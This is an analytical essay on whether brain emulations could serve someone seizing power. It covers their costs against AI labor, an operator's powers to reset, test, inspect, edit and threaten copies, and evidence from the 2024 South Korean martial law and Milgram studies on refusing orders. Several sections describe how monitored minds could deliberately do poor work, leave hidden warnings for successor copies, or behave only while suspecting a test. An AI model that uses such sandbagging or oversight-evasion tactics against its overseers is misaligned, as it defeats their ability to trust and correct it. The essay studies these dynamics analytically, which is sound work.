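Researchers disagree about whether AI labor is getting cheaper relative to human labor. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best AI agents is rising. An analysis of METR's data finds that leading models complete tasks at the edge of their ability for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. It argues that Ord's method divides the budget for very long tasks by the length of a shorter task. GPT-5, for example, completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more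 than $10. The criticism looks right, although models may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap. The dispute hardly matters for emulation, because even Ord's method puts the cost of AI agents at no more than $59 an hour.

| Worker | Cost of one hour's work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation at human speed | About $55,000 | 20,000 chips at $2.74 an hour |
| Emulation at five times human speed | About $11,000 | The same chips, doing five hours' work in one |
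| Senior professional | $200 | The memo's estimate |
| AI, highest estimate | $59 | Ord's method |
| AI, lower estimate | $6 | 3% of the professional's rate |

AI does not beat people at everything. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up a program that people had already optimized heavily. Human experts needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% speedup. Spending on AI was worthwhile only up to a limit, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. An emulated expert who needed the same 16 hours would cost about $175,000.

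METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than real jobs, which involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. An official who has to win over a reluctant general has such a job. But where AI falls short, an employer can hire a living person for $200 an hour, so an emulation is worth its price only if it offers something that neither AI nor a living person will provide.

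### If governments banned advanced AI

A ban or pause on advanced AI could leave emulation as the only permitted route to large numbers of digital experts. The memo calls this the best case for investing in emulation, but an unlikely one. It puts the chance that emulation is useful for safety in principle at 10%, and the chance that world politics then allows a pause at another 10%, for a combined chance of 1%. Both numbers are guesses. The 1% is also a poor guide to the danger of concentrated power, because someone who wants obedient staff may want emulation even if it does not make the world safer.

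The pause would have to last long enough for someone to build an emulation. If the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, it survives T months with probability e^(−hT). A pause that lasts one year on average has a 37% chance of surviving the 12 months that a fairly quick project needs, and a 19% chance of surviving 20 months. If the pause lasts five years on average, the chances rise to 82% and 72%.

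These project times assume that human-level AI already exists and that researchers are allowed to use it. If the pause stops AI short of that level, emulation might not arrive until the 2040s or later. Companies would presumably keep using the AI they already had, so emulations would still face cheap competition for many tasks. The pause might also block emulation, since inspectors looking for secret AI projects would notice 20,000 chips running a single mind. A government that licensed one emulation project and banned the rest would create a monopoly.

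The moratorium argument still holds for a long pause on AI that exempts emulation. If computing power kept growing for twenty years while AI did not improve, an owner of computing infrastructure could run large, loyal emulated workforces that are impossible on today's chips, and there would be no better AI to replace them.

### Cheaper copies and jobs reserved for humans

Distillation could make emulations cheaper than people, but probably not better value than AI. If it cut each copy to 33 chips, the hardware would rent for about $90 an hour, less than half the professional's rate. But a current AI model on 8 to 16 chips costs $22 to $44 an hour and usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. A distilled emulation might cost less to run than a future model that needs 100 chips, but it would probably be less capable too. According to the memo, much of the brain's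 activity has nothing to do with abstract thought, and a faithful copy would have the same inefficiency.

Laws might reserve some jobs for humans, such as judging a case or approving a military strike. According to the memo, emulations would probably not add much legitimacy here, since living people with AI tools could do the same work. That is convincing for an honest court, which has no reason to appoint an emulated judge at $55,000 an hour. But a ruler who expects living judges to refuse orders might pay that much. If the law treated emulations as people, copies of one compliant judge could fill a court, and a rule requiring human approval would give no protection. Legislatures could prevent this by stating that an emulation does not count as a human decision-maker.

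### Wanting one person in particular

An operator may want to emulate a particular person for what that person knows. Learning someone's secrets takes one copy, and running it for a week costs about $9 million, which an intelligence service could afford. This use also requires less scientific progress than an emulated workforce does. Even an emulation that cannot learn might be enough, because an interrogator could ask one question, restart the copy and ask the next.

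The interrogator would still need a scan of the right person, with the memories intact. Present methods would require that person's death, and passwords might change during the months of scanning. Knowledge of how a weapon works, or who took part in a secret program, would stay useful for longer. Targeting another person would become easier after the first successful emulation. The memo argues that people differ mostly in their wiring, while the rules by which neurons change are largely the same. If researchers had worked out those rules by simulating molecules, they could adapt them to a new person by rerunning the software with that person's proteins. They would then need only the new scan.

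A leader's authority is harder to copy. After a leader died, followers might obey an emulation if they accepted it as the same person, and its operator would decide when it spoke. But they could also reject it as a fake or a captive. An AI imitation trained on recordings would be much cheaper if the aim was to hide the leader's death.

A ruler might also want the judgment of a trusted adviser who has died. An AI trained on the adviser's letters and speeches could imitate some of it. An accurate emulation should do better on questions the adviser never discussed, but according to the memo, an early emulation could easily turn out "effectively drunk or insane".

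Many powerful people might hand over their minds voluntarily. Eon promises to "solve death", and the dying people who could afford this would include company founders and perhaps former ministers. Running one emulation continuously for a year would cost about $480 million, so most would probably stay in storage. The operator would have their secrets and would decide when, or whether, to wake them. This would also give it influence over their families. Cheap AI does not weaken this source of power, because the customers are paying for their own survival.

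### When emulation adds to the danger of AI

AI may concentrate control of the infrastructure before anyone runs an emulation. A company with human-level AI could automate the tracing of neurons, and would probably have the chips and the $10 billion needed for a fast project. A monopoly over emulation is therefore more likely if emulation arrives after human-level AI. But the same company would already control a larger and cheaper AI workforce, so it might gain little from the monopoly.

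A company would gain more from emulated workers if its AI refused to help with a seizure of power. If developers trained their models to obey the law and outside inspectors checked that the training worked, a plotter might prefer copies of a loyal human whom nobody had inspected. The memo notes that researchers can see far more of a language model's internal states than of a person's, which should help the inspectors. Some humans are loyal to dictators, although Eon calls a digital human "aligned by definition". If the company's AI would obey any order, the plotter would not need the copies.

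Control of emulation poses a danger separate from that of cheap AI in either of two cases. In the first, bans or safeguards prevent an operator from using obedient AI, but the operator can still run obedient emulations in numbers large enough to matter. A few hundred might be enough to plan a coup. In the second, the operator has a scan of a person whose knowledge, standing or survival matters to others, and a single copy could be enough. Governments could make the first case less likely by applying their rules for advanced AI to emulations as well.

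## How an operator could test, reset, edit and delete minds

An emulation starts out with the opinions, habits and conscience of the person it came from, so an operator who wants obedience has to either scan someone who is already obedient or make the emulation obedient. The operator has powers over it that no employer or jailer has over a living person. Resetting, pausing or slowing a mind requires only ordinary computer skills. Controlling what it sees and hears, or testing it in staged situations, requires a convincing fake world. Reading its intentions requires some neuroscience, and writing a new loyalty into it would require neuroscience that nobody has.

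### Resetting and deleting

Reset probably works without any understanding of the brain. The operator doesn't need to know which synapses store a grudge, because the earlier saved state replaces all of them. Reset should therefore work whether the first emulation copies the brain's low-level workings blindly or depends on a deep understanding of cognition. *Superintelligence 18*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book on advanced AI, leaves open which of these will happen.

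A reset erases everything since the save, including doubts, friendships and plans to escape. It does not change what the person believed before the save, or anything outside the mind. If a copy turned against the operator because of something in its work files, the next copy will read the same files and may reach the same conclusion. Copies can also hide warnings in the notes they leave for their successors. The saved state goes out of date, and if the operator updates the mind with a briefing and saves it again, there is a new state to test.

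*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how advanced AI could keep an institution's values fixed for a very long time, suggests resetting minds often when their jobs need little background knowledge. When a job needs more, supervisors with less exposure to that knowledge could keep retesting the long-running mind and block any catastrophic action. For important decisions, several minds with slightly different experiences could vote. If each of 11 copies independently had a 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most had drifted would be about 0.03%. But voting would not protect against a flaw in the saved state, because all 11 copies would share it.

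Whether a copy accepts deletion depends partly on whether it thinks deletion would kill it. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned toward thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who expects to survive the machine might see replacement by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival, mentions a related view that deleting a copy may be permissible if its memories persist. A reset does not meet that condition, because it erases whatever the copy has learned since it was saved. That loss may seem trivial after an hour, but it is much greater after a year of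 work.

### Controlling time and the senses

A paused copy notices nothing until it wakes and finds that time has passed. An operator can also run a copy slowly. At a hundredth of human speed, an eight-hour working day outside feels like about five minutes to the copy, so it could hardly warn anyone. Slowing a copy doesn't free any hardware, because the copy still fills the memory of 20,000 chips. To free the chips, the operator has to move the copy into storage.

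Running a copy fast can also isolate it. At five times human speed, a week without visitors feels like five weeks. In a talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time, so that they could deal properly with the society outside. An operator can also use speed for surveillance. If a worker runs at human speed and its monitor runs five times faster, the monitor has five minutes to think about each minute of work.

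Everything an emulation sees and hears reaches it through software that the operator controls. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza, who write that someone running a simulated world would have "godlike powers" over its inhabitants, including the power to stage disasters and return to an earlier save. Someone plotting a coup might use this control to hide the purpose of the work from the emulations doing it. One copy could repair a program and another translate a speech without either learning that its work served the coup.

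Deceiving a copy gets harder as its work gets more important. An operator can keep a copy that only fixes code in a fake office, with AI systems playing its colleagues. But a copy that has to persuade a hesitant general to join needs accurate information about that general, and it will hear the general's objections. Each real conversation also gives the copy a chance to check what the operator has told it.

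### Testing and inspecting loyalty

An operator could simulate a coup to see which copies would join it. In one test, a copy might receive a fake order to cut off a parliament's telephones. The operator records the copy's response, resets the copy, changes a detail of the scenario and runs the test again. The reset erases the copy's memory of the test, so it never learns what the tests look like.

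If a copy never refuses in n independent tests, the operator can be 95% confident that it would refuse in fewer than about 3/n of such cases. Showing a refusal rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests. At about $11,000 for an hour of the copy's time, 300 hour-long tests cost about $3.3 million. Showing a rate below 0.1% costs ten times as much. An operator who can afford the hardware can probably afford these tests, but the result only covers situations like the ones tested, and a real coup would include some that the operator didn't anticipate.

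The copy may also suspect a test. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) observe in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that an operator could use this suspicion as a safeguard. A copy that thinks it might be in a test, where rebellion would fail and be punished, has a reason to behave even when the situation is real. But the operator would then have trouble telling loyalty from caution. A cautious copy might rebel once it had good evidence that its choices were real, and it could gather much of that evidence from work such as telephoning army officers.

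Direct inspection might help separate the two. The operator can record every simulated neuron, which nobody can do in a living brain. AI can detect brain activity linked to hidden intentions even from much coarser data on people, according to Scientific American's *Do We Have a Right to Mental Privacy and Cognitive Liberty?* An operator could build a lie detector for one mind by starting thousands of copies from the same saved state, having half of them lie, and training software to spot the difference. The detector should work on other copies from that state, though probably less well as they learn and change.

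Still, the detector can only find a lie the copy is telling. A copy may sincerely intend to follow every order, then change their mind when told to fire on a crowd. Until then, their brain may show no plan to refuse, so the operator would need the staged tests as well.

### Shulman's case for stable loyalty and Hanson's reply

Shulman describes how an operator could combine these powers. The operator saves a promising state of one mind, then uses psychological tests, staged situations and inspection to get a clear picture of its loyalties. Copies of that state work briefly and consent to deletion before their experiences can change their values. Because every copy starts from the same file, Shulman concludes that the operator can produce any number of them with "stable identical motivations".

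The copies consent because they belong to what Shulman calls a superorganism, a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Training could strengthen this willingness. The operator might teach thousands of copies in different ways, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Shulman thinks even a fairly selfish person might want their copies trained this way, since someone who cares equally about two future copies of themselves would want them to care about each other.

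Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values bring smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than Shulman thinks. Workers learn on the job, and copies in different jobs learn different things. There may be no easy way to merge this knowledge into one mind. An operator who keeps returning to a single saved state loses much of it, and the mind that is best on average across tasks may be much worse at each one than a specialist.

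Making a mind more loyal might weaken it in other ways, such as by reducing its mental agility. Hanson points out that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in loyal teams. If people could easily have become even more loyal without losing anything, evolution would probably have made them so already.

Hanson also doubts that shared values help coordination as much as Shulman thinks. Even minds with identical values can coordinate badly, because coordination depends on many other things. Firms and teams share values more closely than nations do, which suggests that agreement gets harder to maintain as groups grow. Hanson thinks Shulman pictures values as a small file that designers could install in every part of a large system. In a real mind, values may be mixed in with everything else, and finding and correcting each divergence could be expensive. Hanson would rather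 rely on property rights, contracts and trade for most purposes. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

Hanson's reply is strongest against the idea of one superorganism running the world, but it is much less reassuring about a few hundred copies that only need to run some ministries for a week. In a note added to the post, Hanson accepts that copies of one intensely trained emulation may do all the work within a given range of tasks, and that they will agree on values more easily and coordinate a bit better. Lost learning also matters less over a week than over years of government. The operator could keep a separate saved state for each job. The changes that training made to twenty specialists might fit on twenty hard drives, though each specialist would need its own loyalty tests.

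Contracts are also of little use to a plotter, who cannot sue a copy for backing out of a coup.

### Threats of deletion or pain

An operator who cannot find a loyal mind might try to frighten a disloyal one into obeying. Resetting that mind after each failure would allow many attempts. If each threat had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 87%. The attempts would not be independent, because the same person would face every threat, and someone with a firm conviction might resist them all.

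Threatening deletion works least well on the copies Shulman's method needs, because a copy that calmly accepts replacement every evening has little reason to fear it. The threat of pain would work on more kinds of minds, and the operator could cause pain by activating the neurons that produce it or by staging a terrible event. But a frightened copy obeys only while it believes someone is watching, and fear can ruin skilled work. Krzanowski and Krzanowski argue in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (2023) that a complete emulation would also have to reproduce the brain's capacity for mental disorders. A tormented copy might therefore break down instead of obeying. The operator could reset it, but would lose its unfinished work.

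In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says it is better to assume that emulations can suffer, even if doubts remain. The article calls it an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if a backup then replaces the suffering copy. The deleted copy would still have felt the pain, even though the backup would not remember it.

### Crude edits and chosen beliefs

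Small chemical changes can noticeably alter a person. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and sedatives such as Valium interfere with forming memories. A difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how people think. An operator could imitate such changes by adjusting the functional model, or imitate brain surgery by switching off a group of its neurons.

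Changing a personality is therefore easy, but changing it in a useful direction is much harder. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. An operator could afford to search for useful edits by testing them on copies. Trying 1,000 edits for one subjective hour each would cost about $11 million. But an edit's effect on loyalty may take months to appear, and running one edited copy for a subjective year would cost about $96 million.

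A large search also finds many false successes. Suppose one edit in 1,000 makes the mind loyal without harming it, and the test wrongly passes 1% of the others. About eleven of every 1,000 edits will pass, but only one of them will have worked. A second, independent test would remove most of the false successes, unless some of those edits had made the mind better at hiding its intentions.

An operator could also tamper with reward, for example by triggering pleasure whenever the copy obeys. This requires a functional model that can learn. The copy might come to crave the reward instead of becoming loyal to a cause, and it would then probably learn to look obedient whenever that was enough to earn the pleasure.

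To make a constitutional lawyer believe that a coup is legal, an editor would have to know how that lawyer's brain stores its views on courts, elections and oaths, and then change all of them consistently. *AGI and Lock-in* describes human values as a combination of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, with no single place where an editor could insert a new value. Researchers have erased particular fear memories in animals by destroying specific groups of cells, which is more precise than using a drug, but removing a fear is far simpler than inserting a political belief.

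For now, an operator would do better to choose someone who is already loyal than to try to make someone loyal. Ordinary persuasion is the most realistic way to instill a belief, and resets would let the operator try thousands of arguments on the same person.

### Emma and the wrongs done to her

Bradley and Saad imagine a company using all these powers together. In their story, set in 2080, OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Testers trick her into thinking she has escaped, then offer her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses wrongly, they erase her memory and adjust her brain. They cause stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. For office work, they make her believe she has just had a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. OpenMind eventually sells her widely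 and prepares special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

One stage of this training lasts ten million subjective years but just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, that would require about a million copies, 500 times as many as all the world's AI chips could run. Bradley and Saad do not offer Emma as a prediction, and nobody could treat an emulation this way on such a scale with present hardware. But much of what OpenMind does, including deceiving Emma, deleting copies and inflicting fear, needs only one copy.

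Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in the story. OpenMind creates Emma merely to use her, destroys her copies, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labor, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. They add that she might suffer in ways no human can imagine, because her training puts her brain into states no human brain has been in.

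OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good on the whole, and that she would not exist without the training. Bradley and Saad answer that a benefit does not cancel a wrong. Someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague still wrongs her, even if he once helped her get a large raise. The finished Emma's happy life also does nothing for the earlier copies that OpenMind deleted. OpenMind could also argue that a less ethical rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad note that if every company reasoned that way, they would create the race that each feared.

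Consent would not solve the problem either. Emma cannot agree to the process that forms her before she exists, and once she exists, the testing depends on keeping her from knowing what is happening. The first objection is weaker for an emulation of a volunteer, who could agree to the tests before the scan. The second still applies, because nobody can give informed consent to a deception whose details they must not know. A volunteer might agree in general terms, as people do when they join a psychology experiment, but could not withdraw once a reset had erased their reasons for wanting to.

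Some people will doubt that software can be conscious. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a person's would make her treatment hard to justify, given how many copies and years are involved. Airlines and drink makers are not allowed to expose their customers to a risk anywhere near that high.

An emulation in Emma's position would find it very hard to complain. A reset can erase her memory of the abuse, and the operator can block or rewrite any message she sends. If the operator deletes the copies that object, the remaining copies will all say they are content. Bradley and Saad point out that OpenMind has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, rather than the suffering itself. An operator could hide suffering by changing how Emma describes her feelings.

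Even an operator who did none of this would have great power over her. As Sandberg noted in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), an emulation's mind "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system", and someone could copy it without its knowledge. Chomanski builds on this by defining people as extremely vulnerable if they need something in order to flourish, can get it from only one source, and that source is free to withhold it. Small children are similarly vulnerable until they grow up, but an emulation with an adult's mind might remain so for as long as it exists, because it cannot leave the operator's hardware unless someone with access moves its file.

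## Whether an emulated person could refuse an illegitimate order

An emulation that cannot leave the operator's hardware can still refuse to work. To refuse an order, a person must know it is wrong, have a chance to say no, and be able to bear the consequences. A single refusal rarely changes much unless others join in or at least notice. An operator can interfere with all of these conditions, though copies of a principled person would have some ways to resist that a lone soldier lacks.

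### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who obeyed

At 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Their helicopters needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused permission three times, starting at 10:46, because the callers would not say clearly what the flight was for. His refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, which gave lawmakers time to reach the building. At 1:02 a.m. the lawmakers called for an end to martial law.

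Kim could refuse simply because he had no clear answer on whether the decree was constitutional. Others objected on legal grounds. When a commander ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, all seven members of his legal office told him it would be unlawful. A legal officer in the Army's 1st Corps gave similar advice, and that corps sent no troops, although others did. *Testing Democratic Resilience*, an article on the constitutional law blog ICONnect, describes many soldiers and police officers as carrying out their orders "half-heartedly".

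Some commanders obeyed. Kwak Jong-keun told prosecutors that the defense minister phoned him at least ten times that night to demand troops at the parliament (The Korea Times, 2024), and he passed the demands on to his officers. A Seoul court sentenced Kwak to nine years in prison and four other former commanders to 10 to 18 years (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). Yoon is still contesting a life sentence for insurrection (Hwang, *Two years after martial law*, 2026).

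Refusal can be hard to recognize even afterwards. Won praises Colonel Cho Seong-hyun, who had orders to bring lawmakers out of the parliament but told his troops not to cross a bridge on the way. In August 2026, prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, the prosecutors deny that the halt was a refusal, although an earlier special prosecutor had judged his response passive or a refusal and did not charge him. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* describes evidence that he told the waiting units to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons. His lawyers say he thought the order was an unannounced counterterrorism drill and held the troops back to avoid a clash.

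The national police chief also obeyed some orders and ignored others. Won credits him with not arresting lawmakers. But the Constitutional Court removed him from office for carrying out orders he knew were unlawful, according to Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*. About 300 police officers had stood around the parliament's entrances.

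Reluctant troops also helped defeat the Moscow coup of August 1991, which collapsed within three days. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit had balked at storming the Russian parliament. MacNair, in *The Psychology of Agents of Repression*, explains such defections by treating power as a psychological experience that depends on people seeing their leaders as legitimate. If that is right, each refusal soldiers hear about makes later refusals easier.

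The law gives some support to people who refuse. Under the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, obeying a superior is no defense to a war crime if the order was manifestly unlawful. A coup order may be much less obviously illegal than an order to shoot prisoners, especially when it comes from an elected president. Asia News Network's *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse* describes a bill that would let soldiers refuse "clearly unlawful" orders without harm to their careers. Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the defense ministry was still considering a version in which soldiers would first object, so that the order could be assessed, and could refuse only in certain cases.

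### Obedience in the laboratory

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had volunteers give what they believed were electric shocks to a "learner" who made mistakes in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. An experimenter urged the volunteers to continue up to 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 volunteers and found that 43.6% continued to 450 volts, though the share depended heavily on the situation.

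| Situation | Volunteers who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another participant gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Baseline: the learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The experimenter leaves | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
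| Two other participants refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

An operator who controls everything a copy sees and hears could recreate the conditions that produced the most obedience. The operator could have a copy draw up a list of names without ever letting it see an arrest or hear anyone object.

The effect of other people's refusal is less certain than the table suggests. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a chapter from a project on open research training, describes a later partial replication in which volunteers who watched someone refuse obeyed as often as those who saw no refusal. One dissenter may not be enough to reduce obedience.

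Many people may obey because they dread a confrontation. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis of Milgram's data in which about 55% of volunteers completed the experiment when stopping meant defying the experimenter face to face, but only 11% when it did not. In the paper's own shortened version of the experiment, 80 Polish volunteers learned at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay. Even so, 90% of those in Milgram's usual role continued to the last switch, at 150 volts, as did 77.5% of those who had first taught the learner. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

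Critics doubt that Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) avoided this problem by using real, mildly painful shocks. Pairs of volunteers took turns shocking each other on orders given through headphones. Only 27 of about 800 people in Caspar's earlier studies had disobeyed, but 108 of 179 did so at least some of the time in the new design. Giving volunteers a scientific reason for the orders cut the average refusal rate from 43% to 20%. Paying them five euro cents per shock cut it from 45% to 25%.

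An operator can always invent a reason for an order. Still, giving someone a mild shock is very different from arresting a parliament, and Caspar warns against drawing conclusions about events such as genocide from laboratory studies.

### What an operator could take away

If Colonel Cho did mistake the order for a drill, he lacked the knowledge to refuse it. An operator could put every copy in that position by staging a false world. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company goes further and gives Emma an aversion to reflecting on her own values, so she might never ask whether an order is right. Nobody knows how to make such an edit. A copy could follow Colonel Kim's example and refuse any order whose purpose it cannot check, but the operator might control every source it could check with.

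A copy can always refuse an order, but this may delay the operator very little. Replacing Kim would have required finding another officer with his authority. An operator could reload a copy's saved state in about 40 seconds, roughly a sixtieth of the delay Kim caused. If the copy could not contact anyone outside, neither lawmakers nor other soldiers would learn that it had refused.

Resets also change the consequences of each choice. An officer who refuses may lose a career, but one who obeys may go to prison, as the Korean commanders did. A copy that expects deletion tonight has no reason to fear a trial in two years. Deletion may not frighten it either. Shulman suggests that copies might accept being replaced, and imagines a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times as long as other copies could take up her life projects. A soldier like that might also accept deletion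 rather than join a coup.

A soldier in a large army may think his own refusal will change nothing, but a copy of an emulated person has a reason to refuse that the soldier lacks. If it knows that 250 others started from the same saved state and face the same order, it can expect most of them to decide as it does. Its refusal would then be part of a mass refusal, even if it never hears from the others.

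### Asking again after each refusal

When the defense minister called for the tenth time, Kwak remembered the earlier calls, but an emulated person who is reset after each request would not remember the previous ones.

Suppose a copy refuses an order with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it refuses in all n runs is p^n, so the chance that it complies at least once is 1 − p^n. If p is 0.95 and the operator runs the copy 50 times, the chance that it complies at least once is about 92%.

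| Chance of refusal in each run | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 26% |

An hour of the copy's time costs about $11,000, so 50 one-hour attempts would cost about $550,000. One success may be enough, because the operator can save the compliant copy and run as many duplicates of it as the hardware allows.

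Saving the copy's state also helps an operator whose plot needs several illegitimate orders. If a copy has a 5% chance of accepting each of ten orders, the chance that a single run accepts all ten is about one in ten trillion. An operator who saves the copy after each success needs only 20 attempts per order on average, or 200 in total, which would cost about $2.2 million. The copy may also become easier to persuade with each order it accepts. Grzyb and Dolinski mention a theory that Milgram's volunteers kept going partly because each shock was only slightly stronger than the last.

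Refusal often looks more like a settled trait than the matter of luck these calculations assume. In the four of Caspar's groups that also had a free-choice round, volunteers gave an average of 68% of the shocks they were told to give, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. If every volunteer had a 68% chance of obeying each of the 64 orders, independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. The largest possible value with that average is 47. Most volunteers must therefore have obeyed nearly always or refused nearly always, though differences between the groups in pay and instructions explain some of the spread.

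If refusal is a settled trait, copies of one person will tend to refuse together. Suppose 90% of the people an operator might scan would never obey a certain order, and the other 10% would obey it half the time. The average refusal rate is still 95%, but if the operator makes 50 attempts on copies of one randomly chosen person, the chance that any copy obeys is only about 10%. After five refusals, the operator can be 99.7% sure that this person will never obey. In general, if p is a person's chance of refusing each attempt, the operator's chance of success in n attempts is 1 minus the average of p^n across the possible people. For n greater than 1, any variation in p makes this chance lower than it would be if everyone refused at the average rate.

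An operator with many stored minds could try another if one refused. In this example, trying 20 people would give an 88% chance that at least one could be persuaded. The operator could also change the story with each attempt, since someone who never yields to a threat may yield to a forged court order. The chance of success with one mind is probably between 10% and 92%, depending on how much the person's answer varies with the situation.

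Copying also removes a protection that a mixed staff provides. If 100 officers each have an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 99.4%, and that officer might warn the rest. If the staff are 100 copies of one person who either always obeys or always refuses, that chance could be as low as 5%.

### Willing effort and hidden sabotage

People who obey an order may still carry it out badly. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. For each shock, the volunteer had to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient volunteers completed all these steps every time. They broke the procedure in 48% of the sequences, compared with 31% for volunteers who later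 quit. Many read out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it.

Under pressure, the obedient volunteers pressed the lever every time, which mattered most to the experimenter, but they often made mistakes in the rest of the procedure. Kaposi and Sumeghy cannot tell whether stress, forgetfulness or a way of coping caused these lapses. Such obedience might be enough for a torturer, but it would be a serious problem for an operator who needs copies to write software, run a ministry or talk a general into joining a coup.

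A copy could also do poor work on purpose. It might pretend to forget a name, choose a weak argument or leave a mistake in a program. It would then not have to confront the operator, and reluctance to confront the experimenter seems to have kept many of Milgram's volunteers obedient. The operator would also be unsure whether the poor work was deliberate, much as prosecutors still disagree about Colonel Cho.

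Suppose honest mistakes spoil 2% of the tasks done by a copy of an emulated person. If sabotage raises the failure rate to 4%, the operator has to check about 480 tasks for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If sabotage raises it only to 2.5%, the operator has to check about 6,600. The operator could reach these numbers sooner by pooling results from all the copies, which would probably sabotage their work in similar ways, and AI could check programs and documents cheaply. A phone call to win over a general is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether a more enthusiastic caller would have succeeded.

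Hidden sabotage is therefore most promising in work that depends on judgment, and where a single mistake is enough. A copy that makes one bad decision on the night of a coup could do great harm to the plot without noticeably raising its average error rate, but it would have to know that the coup was happening that night.

### Promises made before the scan

A person who agrees to become an emulation can foresee being reset, and might decide before the scan never to help remove an elected government, whatever reason anyone gives. Every saved state would then contain that promise, so the operator could only try to persuade the emulation to break it. If a copy makes the promise only after the scan, the operator can undo it by restoring an earlier saved state.

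Such a promise would have to cover arguments that seem convincing. Suppose a copy would accept a sound argument for an unusual order 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If it hears only one argument, it is 18 times as likely to accept a sound argument as a false one. But an operator who can try up to 50 false arguments, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 92% chance of finding one that works. A copy that knows this should give almost no weight to being convinced, because a dishonest operator would convince a copy about as often as an honest one would.

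A promise to refuse every unusual order would sometimes do harm, because an emulated officer who kept it might refuse to defend a parliament against a real coup. A rule that allowed exceptions would be more useful in an emergency, but the operator would try to fake the circumstances that justify an exception.

Promises also do little against someone who sets out to build an obedient workforce, who would scan loyal followers and reject volunteers whose tests revealed scruples. A firm promise protects much better when an honest project scans people for ordinary work and a plotter later seizes the project. The plotter would inherit minds chosen for other reasons and might not have time to scan anyone else.

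### Comparison with AI built to obey the law

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to assist with coups. It says systems that do AI research should also refuse to help anyone bypass security or give later systems secret loyalties. It wants several independent groups to test whether the systems follow these rules.

It is difficult to write rules for when an AI should refuse an order. Forethought asks how much legal risk an AI should accept, and what it should do when it lacks the context to judge an order or when authorities disagree about the law in a constitutional crisis. A system that refused too readily would be less useful for ordinary work, and militaries may hesitate to let AI judge whether orders are legitimate. At the time of Forethought's 2025 report, military AI systems only followed instructions and left legal compliance to their human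 operators. Even a system that could refuse might accept a carefully written justification, which a plotter could prepare with another AI's help.

An emulation would face the same uncertainties, but it would start with a person's conscience and some knowledge of the law. Its conscience could help when an order is legal but wrong. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI that replaces senior engineers follows any legal instruction, including unethical ones that later make a coup possible. A human engineer might have objected, and so might an emulation of that engineer.

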